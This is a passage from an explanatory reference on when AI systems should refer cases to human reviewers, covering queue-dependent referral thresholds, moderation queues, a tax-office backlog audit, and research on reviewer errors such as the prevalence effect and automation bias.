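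The sum is easy if no later referrals follow. Suppose a review costs \$8, an error costs \$200, each waiting case costs \$0.50 per period, and the reviewers have a 50% chance of finishing a case in any period. A review then takes two periods on average, so a new case stays for $2(b+1)$ periods and adds $b+1$ dollars of waiting. With an empty queue the threshold is $(8+1)/200$, or 4.5%. With 20 cases waiting it is $(8+21)/200$, or 14.5%. (Saketos and colleagues don't charge for the period in which a case arrives, which lowers both figures by a quarter of a percentage point.)

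Later referrals make the threshold climb much faster. To count the delay they suffer, imagine that the new case always lets the others go first. The order makes no difference to the total waiting time, so the extra delay is simply the time until the new case leaves, which happens when the queue is finally empty. If another referral arrives with a 40% chance in each period, the queue shrinks by only a tenth of a case per period, and the new case stays for $10(b+1)$ periods:

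| Cases already waiting | Threshold with no later referrals | Threshold if referrals keep arriving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 7% | 19% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 31.5% |
| 20 | 14.5% | 56.5% |
| 38 | 23.5% | No case is worth referring |

The last column assumes that the bank keeps referring cases at the same rate however long the queue gets. A bank that followed the rule would refer fewer cases as the queue grew, so its thresholds would probably lie between those in the two columns.

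*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) also finds that thresholds are the best policy, using a mathematical model in which experts are overloaded and the AI's reliability drifts.

### Learning error rates from finished reviews

The rule depends on $p$, which may be unknown for a new system. Saketos and colleagues assume that the software attaches a confidence level to each answer, but that nobody knows at first how often answers at each level are right. The system can learn whether an answer was right only by referring the case and waiting for a reviewer to finish it, so collecting this information lengthens the queue.

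The obvious method, using the average so far, can go badly wrong. If the first few reviews at some level happen to find no errors, the system stops referring cases at that level and so gets no more feedback that could correct the mistake.

The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose, KL-PBD, assumes the worst instead. For each level it takes the lowest accuracy $q$ that the finished reviews leave plausible, and applies the referral rule as if that were the truth. If a share $a$ of the $n$ reviewed answers were right, $q$ is the smallest value for which

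$$n\left[a\ln\frac{a}{q} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-q}\right] \le \ln T + \ln\ln T,$$

where $T$ is the number of periods. A level with no finished reviews gets an accuracy of zero, which makes referral attractive. As reviews come in, the estimate moves towards the real accuracy. A mistake in this direction corrects itself, because a system that trusts the software too little refers more cases and learns from them.

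Over 100,000 periods, a level's assumed accuracy is 50% after 20 reviews without an error, 87% after 100 and 95.5% after 300. With the 4.5% threshold from the simplified case, the system would therefore need about 300 clean reviews before it decided cases at that level without review. With 20 cases waiting and a threshold of 14.5%, it would need about 90. Requiring less evidence when the queue is long is reasonable while reviewers have little time. But if the software errs in 2% of cases, the system needs around 1,500 reviews to bring the assumed error rate below 4.5%, even though the true rate is well under that threshold.

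Saketos and colleagues measure regret, the extra loss from having to learn the accuracies instead of knowing them from the start. They prove that KL-PBD's regret grows at worst roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so the regret per case shrinks towards zero. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

They then tested it on three sets of questions with known answers, two in mathematics and one from medical exams. Small language models answered each question 20 times, and the confidence level was the number of answers that agreed. In the main runs, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 for each period of waiting. One question arrived in each period, and the reviewers had a 35% chance of finishing a review in that period, so they could handle at most about a third of the questions.

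On the mathematics questions, a simple rule that took the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right did about as well as KL-PBD over 100,000 periods. On the medical questions agreement meant little. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. There the simple rule's regret was 20 to 65 times that of KL-PBD+, a less cautious version of the algorithm. KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in all six pairings of a model with a question set, up to four times lower than the original, so the original was too cautious. Algorithms that ignored the queue generally did far worse unless reviewers finished every case at once. (These ratios compare regret, and the differences in total cost are much smaller.)

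The questions and the models' answers were real, but the queue was simulated and an answer key stood in for the reviewers. The costs were also unlike a bank's. With a review costing a quarter as much as an error, an answer was worth referring only if it had at least a 30.6% chance of being wrong, even when the queue was empty. A system can learn from a few dozen reviews that an answer is wrong a third of the time. The invented bank has to distinguish a 2% chance of error from a 5% chance, which takes far longer, and the experiments provide little evidence of how well the method works in that case.

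### Which posts to review, and in what order

Saketos and colleagues treat all waiting cases as equally urgent. On a social network, the harm from waiting varies widely, because a harmful post does damage while people are looking at it. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a platform that makes three decisions. As soon as a post arrives, the software keeps or removes it based on whether posts of that type are harmful on average. The software also decides whether to add the post to the review queue. Whenever a reviewer is free, the software picks the next post for them to review. If the reviewer disagrees with the software's initial decision, the platform reverses it.

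For admission, let $r$ be the expected harm per period from relying on the software's verdict, which includes the harm of wrongly removing a good post. Let $\ell$ be the number of periods for which people will view the post, and $Q$ the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The software admits the post if

$$\beta\, r\, \ell \ge Q,$$

where $\beta$ sets how much delay the platform tolerates. With a single type of post and a lifetime of 400 periods, Lykouris and Weng set $\beta$ to 1/20. If $r$ is 0.5, the software admits posts while ten or fewer are waiting. If its verdict is nearly always right and $r$ is only 0.05, it stops once two are waiting.

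To choose the next post for review, the software multiplies the number of waiting posts of each type by the speed at which reviewers handle that type. It then sends the reviewer the oldest post of the type with the highest result, so types with long queues or quick reviews get priority. With thousands of types, most queues would hold a single post or none, so a later version of the algorithm groups types that take about equally long to review.

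Lykouris and Weng use a small example to show why a platform needs both software and people. In each period, one post arrives and the only reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a review, so the reviewer can check at most half the posts. If the software decides everything, the platform suffers the full expected harm on every post, twice as much as if the reviewer promptly checked half of them. If every post goes to the reviewer, the queue grows by one post every two periods, and soon each post waits until nobody is viewing it any more. Reviews then come too late to prevent much harm, and in the long run the harm is almost as high as with software alone.

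### A queue for informative cases

The admission rule can fail when the platform doesn't yet know how harmful each type of post is. In another of Lykouris and Weng's examples, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but people view videos for a much shorter time. An algorithm that ranks posts by how much harm a review could prevent always faces a longer queue of text posts and never selects a video for review. It therefore never learns that videos are harmful, and keeps all of them online. This is the selective labels problem again, but here the queue causes it.

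One remedy is a second queue that holds at most one post, which reviewers check before any others. The software puts a post there if it can't yet determine whether posts of that type do more harm than good. The limit of one reduces the delay to other reviews. Once the software can make that determination for a type of post, such as videos, it stops sending that type to the second queue.

In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the algorithm without the second queue reviewed no videos. The full algorithm learned early on that videos were mostly harmful, and its total loss was lower. The second queue helps less if people view videos only briefly, because misjudging them then does little damage, or if people view them for nearly as long as text posts, because the simpler algorithm then starts reviewing them anyway.

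Another simulation tested the admission rule with known types but uneven staffing. In every 5,000 periods, nine reviewers worked for the first 4,000 and two for the rest. One competing rule adjusted admissions using the arrival rates and staff rota, both given in advance, but didn't use the length of the queue. It did much worse than the rule based on the number of waiting posts, which stayed close to the theoretical benchmark. A bank that schedules its thresholds by hour of the day would probably get only part of the benefit of adjusting them to the queue.

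Both groups of researchers assume that reviewers are always right, so they overstate the benefit of referral. A bank can add its reviewers' error rate to the threshold, as in the basic cost rule. If reviewers make more mistakes when rushed, that rate also rises as the queue grows, and the threshold should rise faster than it does in either model.

### Sharing cases out, or spending more on software

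Reviewers rarely have equal skills, and the best one can't take every case. Wu and colleagues handle this with a counter for each reviewer or model. If a reviewer should get 25% of the cases, her counter goes up by 0.75 when she gets one and down by 0.25 when somebody else does, but never below zero. The system subtracts a multiple of the counter from each reviewer's or model's estimated accuracy and gives the case to the one with the highest score. If the multiple is one percentage point, a reviewer with an accuracy of 90% and a counter of 10 scores 80%, so the case goes to a colleague with an accuracy of 85% and a counter of 2, who scores 83%.

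The counter works as a self-adjusting shadow price. But it tracks how far each person is above an agreed share, not how many cases are on her desk, so it doesn't reflect illness or a run of slow cases.

Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, change the amount of automation instead. In their model a chatbot can try each customer request first, at a cost, and the requests it fails to resolve join a queue for a human agent. The system should switch the chatbot on for a type of request when

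$$r\,p\,Q \ge V.$$

In this formula, $Q$ is the number of such requests waiting for the agent, $p$ is the chance that the chatbot resolves one, $r$ is the cost of leaving one unresolved, and $V$ is a weight on the chatbot's price. A bank could use the same idea to decide when to pay for a slower, more expensive model or an extra identity check.

The model allows long queues because it penalizes requests still unresolved at the end but not the time customers spend waiting before then. With the value of $V$ in the main theorem and 10,000 requests, the chatbot would stay off until 45 requests of the type it handles best were waiting, and until 445 were waiting of a type it resolves only a quarter of the time. A company that cares about waiting times would want to switch the chatbot on much sooner. In simulations on invented data, the method did better than always using the chatbot or never using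 it.

### Meta's moderation queues

The published work closest to a deployed system comes from Facebook. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that the company uses to plan its review work. User reports and classifiers create jobs, which go into queues by language, market and suspected violation. Each job has a review value, which depends on how many people will probably see the post, how severe the violation would be, and how long the review takes.

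According to Lykouris and Weng, Meta's system first picks a queue that suits the free reviewer's skills, then assigns the job in that queue with the highest review value. They describe admission as two fixed thresholds, with people reviewing only the posts in between. Meta's published method thus adapts the order of review to the load, but not the decision to refer. When there are more jobs than reviewers can handle, this has much the same effect as raising the threshold, because no one reviews the lowest-ranked jobs. Those jobs stay in the queue, though, and somebody has to decide what to do with them.

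Facebook simulates changes to its review queues and staffing because it can't easily test them on only part of its staff. Most reviewers work on several queues, so changing one queue affects the others, and hiring decisions are hard to reverse. The simulator replays past jobs using their actual handling times, the reviewers' log-in times, and the growth in a post's views while it waits for review.

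In one example, managers consider moving a queue to a centre in Texas:

| | Reviewer hours | Hours of work | Utilisation | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | 1,660 | 1,601 | 96.4% | 189 seconds |
| Queue moved to Texas | 1,660 | 1,653 | 99.6% | 1,343 seconds |

In a simulation by Makhijani and colleagues, 52 more hours of work, an increase of 3%, made the average job take seven times as long. The hours of work come from historical data. The researchers disguised the scales on their charts to protect company information, and they don't show how much the simulator improved the live queues.

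Lykouris and Weng also cite a paper on a method that Meta has deployed at scale. The method recalibrates the scores of several classifiers as reviewers' decisions come in, and gives uncertain posts a higher score so that people look at them. Its deployment is evidence that a large platform can learn from its review queue while running it. The evidence here for a threshold that moves with the length of the queue comes from proofs and simulations.

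### What happens to cases nobody reviews

An organisation that refers more cases than its reviewers can handle needs a default for the rest. It can approve them, refuse them or keep holding them. Sometimes it does nothing until a legal time limit passes and the cases expire.

| Default | Example | Who mostly bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | A suspicious payment goes out | The bank or the defrauded customer |
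| Refuse | The bank returns the payment | Customers whose payments were sound |
| Hold | The payment stays in the queue | The customer and the payee |
| Expire | A tax office can no longer correct a bill | The public purse, or a taxpayer who had paid too much |

The models also differ in what happens to a referred case before a reviewer gets to it. In Saketos and colleagues' model, the system holds the case until it is reviewed, however long that takes. In Lykouris and Weng's, the software's first decision stands in the meantime. A British bank can't hold a suspicious payment past the legal deadlines, so if nobody reviews the payment in time, the hold ends in one of the other outcomes.

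The default also changes which cases are worth referring. Suppose the bank approves whatever its reviewers don't reach in time, and they reach a case with probability $g$. A referral then prevents an error only with probability $g$, but the customer waits either way. If the waiting costs $W$ and the bank pays for a review only when one takes place, it should refer when

$$p > \frac{c + W/g}{C}.$$

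If a review costs \$8, an error costs \$200 and waiting costs \$5, a referral is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 6.5% if reviewers reach every case, 9% if they reach half and 29% if they reach a tenth. The threshold rises because referring a payment that nobody reviews makes the customer wait without changing the decision.

A bank that refuses or holds unreviewed payments has less reason to shorten the queue, since customers bear most of the cost. The \$1 an hour in the first example is mainly the customer's loss. A bank that counts only its own expenses might put it at a few cents, and its referral threshold would then hardly change as the queue grew. A bank that approves unreviewed payments by default bears more of the cost of its backlog, at least where it has to refund fraud victims.

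### The backlog in Baden-Württemberg's tax offices

In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, the tax administration uses software to monitor unfinished cases and put them on digital lists, where entries have piled up for years. One list contains taxpayers whose deadline has passed without an assessment. Another contains provisional assessments, which officials made while some fact was uncertain. The third contains open assessments that will soon become final because the legal time limit is running out. Officials must check every entry at least once a year and record the result in a note.

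In December 2022, the digital checklists of Baden-Württemberg's tax administration held about 800,000 entries, according to *Umgang der Steuerverwaltung mit digitalen Prüflisten* (2024), a report by the state's court of audit, the Rechnungshof. About 470,000 of the entries were provisional assessments, and 141,000 of those concerned the tax years 2000 to 2015. At ten minutes per entry, checking every entry once a year would require more than 80 full-time officials.

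The auditors visited eight of the state's 62 income tax offices in 2023. The lists at these offices had about 110,000 entries, and officials had left a note on only 29% of them. The share was 8% on the list of missing assessments and 43% on the list of cases about to expire, so officials evidently gave the more urgent list some priority. Section heads were supposed to check samples and should have noticed the missing notes.

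The auditors then examined 1,605 income tax entries and found that 1,407 (88%) should no longer have been on the lists. Many could have been cleared with a few clicks. For example, an office had rejected a return as too late but had not recorded this, so the software kept monitoring a closed case. In most of the provisional cases that the auditors criticised, the uncertainty had disappeared years earlier and nobody had noticed. The auditors had deliberately picked older entries for two of the three lists, so the 88% doesn't apply to all 800,000.

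The stale entries hid others that mattered. Some taxpayers had filed no return, and officials should have estimated their income and sent them a bill. The software deleted 63 such entries when the time limit expired at the end of 2022, whether or not anyone had looked at them. In a sample of 260 provisional entries, offices had let the time limit pass without a final check on about €500,000 of income and deductions. The tax on that amount is small for a state, but the full list had 470,000 provisional entries.

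The software deleted expired entries from one list, which shortened the list and hid the lost tax. It could not delete expired provisional cases from the other, so these stayed until an official closed them, and the list became too long to be useful. A bank could avoid both problems by removing expired cases from the working queue but still recording their number and the money involved.

The Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg recommended that the offices work through the lists, that the finance ministry monitor their progress, and that officials be trained to avoid needless entries. It also wanted the system to keep the reasons for open assessments in one central place, since an official who opens an entry years later otherwise has to search for the reason. The ministry raised no objections.

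## How accurately reviewers decide referred cases

The queueing models assume that reviewers never make mistakes, and the cost rule uses a single error rate, $h$. Real error rates vary with the mix of cases, the advice on the screen and the time of day. Whatever leads reviewers to let fewer faulty payments through often also leads them to stop more valid ones.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate two factors that an error rate combines. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell the two kinds of case apart, and the *criterion* is how much evidence the person requires before raising an alarm.

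Suppose every payment gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions of sound and faulty payments follow two bell curves of equal width, and the reviewer stops any payment whose impression exceeds a certain level. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, and $\kappa$ how far the reviewer's level lies above the midpoint between them. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, the reviewer lets through a share $m$ of the faulty payments and wrongly stops a share $w$ of the sound ones, where

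$$m = \Phi(\kappa - \delta/2), \qquad w = \Phi(-\kappa - \delta/2).$$

In an earlier example, the invented bank's reviewers let through 20% of the faulty payments and stopped 1% of the sound ones. That corresponds to a $\delta$ of 3.17 and a $\kappa$ of 0.74. Equally skilled reviewers with a neutral criterion ($\kappa = 0$) would get 5.7% of both kinds wrong. On a day with 180 faulty and 1,996 sound referrals, and with each wrongful stop costing \$20, the two teams compare like this:

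| Criterion | Faulty payments let through | Sound payments stopped | Correct decisions | Daily loss if a faulty payment costs \$200 | Daily loss if it costs \$5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to stop | 36 | 20 | 97.4% | \$7,600 | \$180,400 |
| Neutral | 10 | 113 | 94.3% | \$4,300 | \$53,200 |

The reluctant team is right more often and loses the bank more money. If $q$ is the faulty share of referrals, $C$ the cost of a faulty payment and $S$ the cost of a wrongful stop, the cheapest criterion is

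$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\delta}\,\ln\frac{(1-q)\,S}{q\,C}.$$

If both mistakes cost the same, this gives a criterion of 0.76, almost exactly the reluctant team's. At \$200 per faulty payment it gives 0.03. At \$5,000 it gives –0.98, which means stopping more than a quarter of the sound payments to catch nearly all the faulty ones. A bank that rewards reviewers for how often they are right therefore encourages them to let too many faulty payments through.

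### The prevalence effect

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

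Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in everyday work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. People may concentrate harder when they know they are in a study, which could explain some of this very large difference.

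*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the best summary of the laboratory work. This meta-analysis combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a task where about half the cases contained a target and one where 1% to 30% did. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards answering "nothing there" by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity did not reliably change, and professionals showed no clear difference from novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, a sign of publication bias, so the true average is probably somewhat smaller. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for the analysis.

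The shift was almost one standard deviation larger in experiments that told people after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, and people come to expect that. Reviewers at a bank rarely get such prompt feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them than in laboratory studies. But radiologists don't get prompt feedback either, and they still missed more cancers at work.

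A second explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often the minds of 60 people wandered while they searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. They attribute most misses of low-prevalence targets to mind wandering. This is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, because distracted people should also become worse at telling cases apart. The cause matters in practice because a break might relieve boredom but would do little to change a learned expectation.

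The prevalence of each type of target also matters. In a smartphone game about airport screening, players spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A bank's reviewers may likewise recognise common frauds quickly but overlook a type they see once a year.

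Referral itself counteracts the effect by concentrating the faults. If people reviewed all 100,000 payments, one in 500 would be faulty, whereas among the referrals it is about one in 12. Random checks put reviewers in the worst position, because only about one in 5,000 of the payments that went straight through is faulty. (Rarity can't explain the poorly examined random tax returns in Germany, where errors were common.)

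### How the referral threshold changes reviewers' errors

If reviewers adjust their criterion to the mix of cases, the bank's referral threshold affects how many faults they miss. Suppose the reviewers' sensitivity stays at 3.17 and they always choose the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes. For the three thresholds in the first table of this reference, the signal detection formulas then give:

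| Threshold | Faulty payments referred | Faulty share of referrals | Share that reviewers let through | Faulty payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 140 | 41% | 7% | 130 |
| Middle | 180 | 15% | 15% | 153 |
| Low | 190 | 6% | 24% | 145 |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low sends reviewers ten more faulty payments, but they stop eight fewer because the extra 2,000 sound payments make them more reluctant to stop anything. A real bank might see a smaller effect, because reviewers may not adjust this fully and a phone call can settle a case regardless of what they expected. But a bank that lowers its threshold should measure how many faults its reviewers stop, since they can stop fewer even when more are referred to them.

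### When most referrals have the same answer

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that found the opposite of the prevalence effect. The paper first shows that systems trained to defer hard cases refer a lopsided mix. In one set of chest X-rays, only 3.2% of the training images showed the condition being detected. When the system referred a tenth of all images, it referred 38% to 48% of those with the condition, depending on the method.

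They then asked 226 people recruited online to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90% non-smooth ones. Nobody learned whether their answers were right. People did *worse* on whichever kind they saw most:

| Share of smooth galaxies | Accuracy on smooth galaxies |
|---|---|
| 90% | 62% |
| 50% | 72% |
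| 10% | 79% |

The fall to 62% was statistically significant, but the difference between the last two rows was not. Pesenti and colleagues compare their participants to students who have ticked "B" five times in a row and begin to doubt themselves. In an exploratory analysis, people in the lopsided groups who switched answers after a long run of identical ones were more likely to switch wrongly, which did not happen in the balanced group.

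The result may differ from the prevalence effect because feedback was missing. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without learning the correct answers. As one category became rarer, people counted more borderline items as part of it. This shift would also make them less accurate on the common category.

The volunteers were untrained and sorted pictures of galaxies, so the figures don't transfer to a bank, but the direction of the effect might. Reviewers who never learn what happened to the payments they released could start blocking sound ones because they can't believe that 92% of referrals are fine. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix of cases may be uneven. This would take almost no effort, but they did not test it in their experiment.

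### Over-reliance on a displayed recommendation

Reviewers often see the system's recommendation before they decide. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow such advice even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms, each with an assessment that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the assessment was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

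Training may not prevent reviewers from being misled by faulty automated advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. Those given only sound advice scored 85%, while those given advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73%.

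AI advice can still improve accuracy overall. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. So the AI's advice caused fewer than two errors per 100 scans and prevented many more. In a hiring study that BrainFacts also describes, showing people ratings on several factors instead of one overall score reduced over-reliance, but reminding them that they were responsible for the final decision did not.

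Showing reviewers the model's recommendation is less likely to help with referred cases, because many are referred when the model's confidence is low. Suppose a reviewer of doubtful insurance claims gets 80% right alone, 95% when shown a correct recommendation, and 45% when shown a wrong one. Displaying the recommendation raises the reviewer's accuracy only if it is right for more than 70% of the referred claims, and the model may well do worse than that on low-confidence claims. Pesenti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which seeing the model's prediction for deferred cases anchored people's judgement and affected their performance.

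### Fatigue and changing accuracy

Accuracy can also change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms in workshops correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy women in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Tired reviewers at the bank would likewise stop more sound payments. In a public dataset of online image labelling, Mou and colleagues found nine people who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second half of their session. The galaxy sorters' accuracy, however, did not change over 150 images.

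If the reviewer's error rate depends on the time $t$ as well as the case $x$, the rule for learning to defer becomes

$$p(x) - h(x,t) > \frac{c}{C}.$$

When $c/C$ is 4%, a payment with an 8% chance of being faulty should go to a reviewer who is currently wrong 2% of the time, but not to the same reviewer two hours later if their error rate has risen to 5%.

Mou and colleagues built a system that does this. It learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session and can also take account of whether the latest referred cases were decided correctly. They tested it on small photographs with simulated people, whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators:

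| | Ordinary learning to defer | System that tracks the person |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator with a sharp late drop | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Second annotator | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Third annotator | 93.9% | 94.8% |

Replaying the annotators' real answers produced similar gains, though the third gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Similar systems also did better on chest X-rays and abusive posts, but those tests used invented or exaggerated changes in accuracy. No clinicians or moderators took part in a live test.

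Most of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern in the person's accuracy. Without feedback on recent decisions, the system lost at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback became more useful when the person's accuracy departed from that pattern. A bank could get much of the benefit by finding out when its reviewers make the most mistakes and scheduling difficult cases for other times. Referring fewer cases to people is harder, because the bank still needs them for payments that are above the authority limit or unlike any seen before.

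If the system stops referring cases to a tired reviewer, it gets no evidence of whether the reviewer has recovered, so it has to send that reviewer an occasional case to check. Mou and colleagues warn that managers could use the system's records on reviewers to monitor individual workers, and they recommend using them only to decide where cases go.

### Approval and override rates

Organisations often judge human review by how often people accept what the software suggests. Hospitals have some of the best data, because prescribing software warns doctors about risky drug orders and records what they do next. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji, Slight and colleagues examined more than 157,000 such alerts. Doctors overrode 53% of them, and experts who reviewed a sample of the overrides judged about half to be appropriate.

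The share of overrides that were appropriate varied widely by type of warning. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy warnings, and the experts considered 92% of those overrides appropriate. Doctors overrode a similar share of warnings about patients with weak kidneys (78%), but the experts considered only 12% of those overrides appropriate.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the company reported that users approve 93% of these requests, and it worried that people stop paying attention to what they approve. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They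 seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it.

Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders fear "automation complacency", in which bored employees overlook the mistakes of models that are usually right.

A high approval rate doesn't show that reviewers decide cases accurately. Of the hypothetical bank's 2,176 referrals, 1,996 are sound, so a perfect reviewer would release 91.7%, as would one who stopped every twelfth payment without reading any. Reviewers who let through a fifth of the faulty payments release 92.5%. A reviewer who decides about 60 cases a day would have to work for months before the bank could distinguish those two rates.

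A rate of 100% over hundreds of cases would be alarming in this queue, where about one case in twelve should be stopped, but normal in a queue where one in 10,000 is faulty. The rate is informative only if the bank knows the right answer for at least some of the cases.

### Planted test cases

Organizations can measure reviewers' errors directly by planting cases with known answers. Airport screening systems in many countries do this by adding images of fictitious weapons to the scans of passengers' bags, then immediately telling the screener that the weapon was a test. Screeners who fall below a monthly standard get extra training. Crosman reports a similar suggestion for banks.

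If a reviewer misses 20 of 100 planted faults, their true miss rate could be anywhere between about 12% and 28%. With two planted cases per reviewer per day, the bank would need 50 working days to estimate one person's miss rate that precisely, although it would know the whole team's average within days.

Planted cases may also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which students searched for rare letters among similar ones. In the first, with 102 students, the researchers added 50 trials with feedback to 250 ordinary ones. Students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. It made no difference whether the added trials came in one block or were scattered.

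In a later eye-tracking experiment, 32 students found 75.6% of the real targets with planted cases and 68.0% without them. With planted cases, the students looked first at items that resembled the usual planted target, but they did not look at more items before giving up. The fourth experiment suggested that planted cases help mainly by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback.

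The benefit did not extend to other targets. In an experiment with 160 students and two possible targets, students who saw only one target in planted cases got no better at finding the other. If a bank plants only fake-builder frauds, its reviewers will probably get better at spotting fake builders but not other kinds of fraud.

Planting cases is also expensive, since the eye-tracking experiment used one planted case for every three real ones. At the bank, that ratio would add 725 cases a day, which would cost \$5,800 at \$8 each and occupy 12 reviewers. If reviewers caught 7.6 percentage points more of the 180 faulty payments, they would stop about 14 more. That would save \$2,700 a day if each faulty payment loses \$200, or \$68,000 if each loses \$5,000. A bank with small losses per fault should plant only enough cases to measure its reviewers' accuracy.

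### Deciding first, second readers and shorter shifts

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the system's answer should prevent them from copying it. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The method makes reviewers more independent, which helps only where the system's advice is poor, as it may often be in referred cases.

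A second reader catches some of what the first one misses. If each lets through a share $m$ of the faulty payments and their mistakes have a correlation of $\rho$, both let through

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

With $m$ at 20%, both readers miss 4% of faults if their mistakes are unrelated and 12% if $\rho$ is 0.5. Two people who see the same rare faults on the same screen probably make related mistakes. At 12%, having second readers check every released payment would stop about 14 more faulty ones a day for roughly \$16,000 in reviewing time, which is worthwhile only if faults are costly.

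Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second reader reduced the prevalence effect and one in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 study, found that screening with planted cases was no more sensitive than double reading, so a bank that already has second readers may gain little in detection by adding planted cases.

Many other attempts to counter the prevalence effect have failed. Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove it, and neither did showing them which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at. Filming them improved detection in general but left the effect intact. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of the manipulations Wolfe and colleagues tried in a later study, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation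 of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, though prevalence had a stronger influence than reward.

The evidence for workload caps and rotation is mostly indirect. One study that Mou and colleagues draw on found that trainee radiologists' performance declined over each workday and partly recovered after the midday break, which supports regular breaks. If mind wandering causes most misses, rotating people between tasks should also help. But capping cases per person doesn't reduce the total, so the bank has to hire more reviewers or refer fewer cases.

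### The dispute over human review as a safeguard

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that giving a person the final decision doesn't make a flawed system safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and made two objections. The first is that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, as research on over-reliance shows. The second is that the policies let governments adopt faulty systems and then blame the employees who oversee them. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review both before the system went into use.

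Doubts about human review have also spread among financial regulators and firms, mainly over its use with generative AI and agents. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, thought retaining overall accountability mattered more. At three roundtables the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems may do (Bank of England, 2026).

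The Bank of England runs a consortium on AI with industry members, who speak for themselves, not the Bank. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members debated whether a human in the loop is enough. One thought that errors may become so varied and hard to detect that firms need real-time monitoring of a system's individual parts. The June minutes record an observation that firms rely widely on human review but that it may not be practical everywhere. Members suggested exercises that simulate bad outcomes as an alternative.

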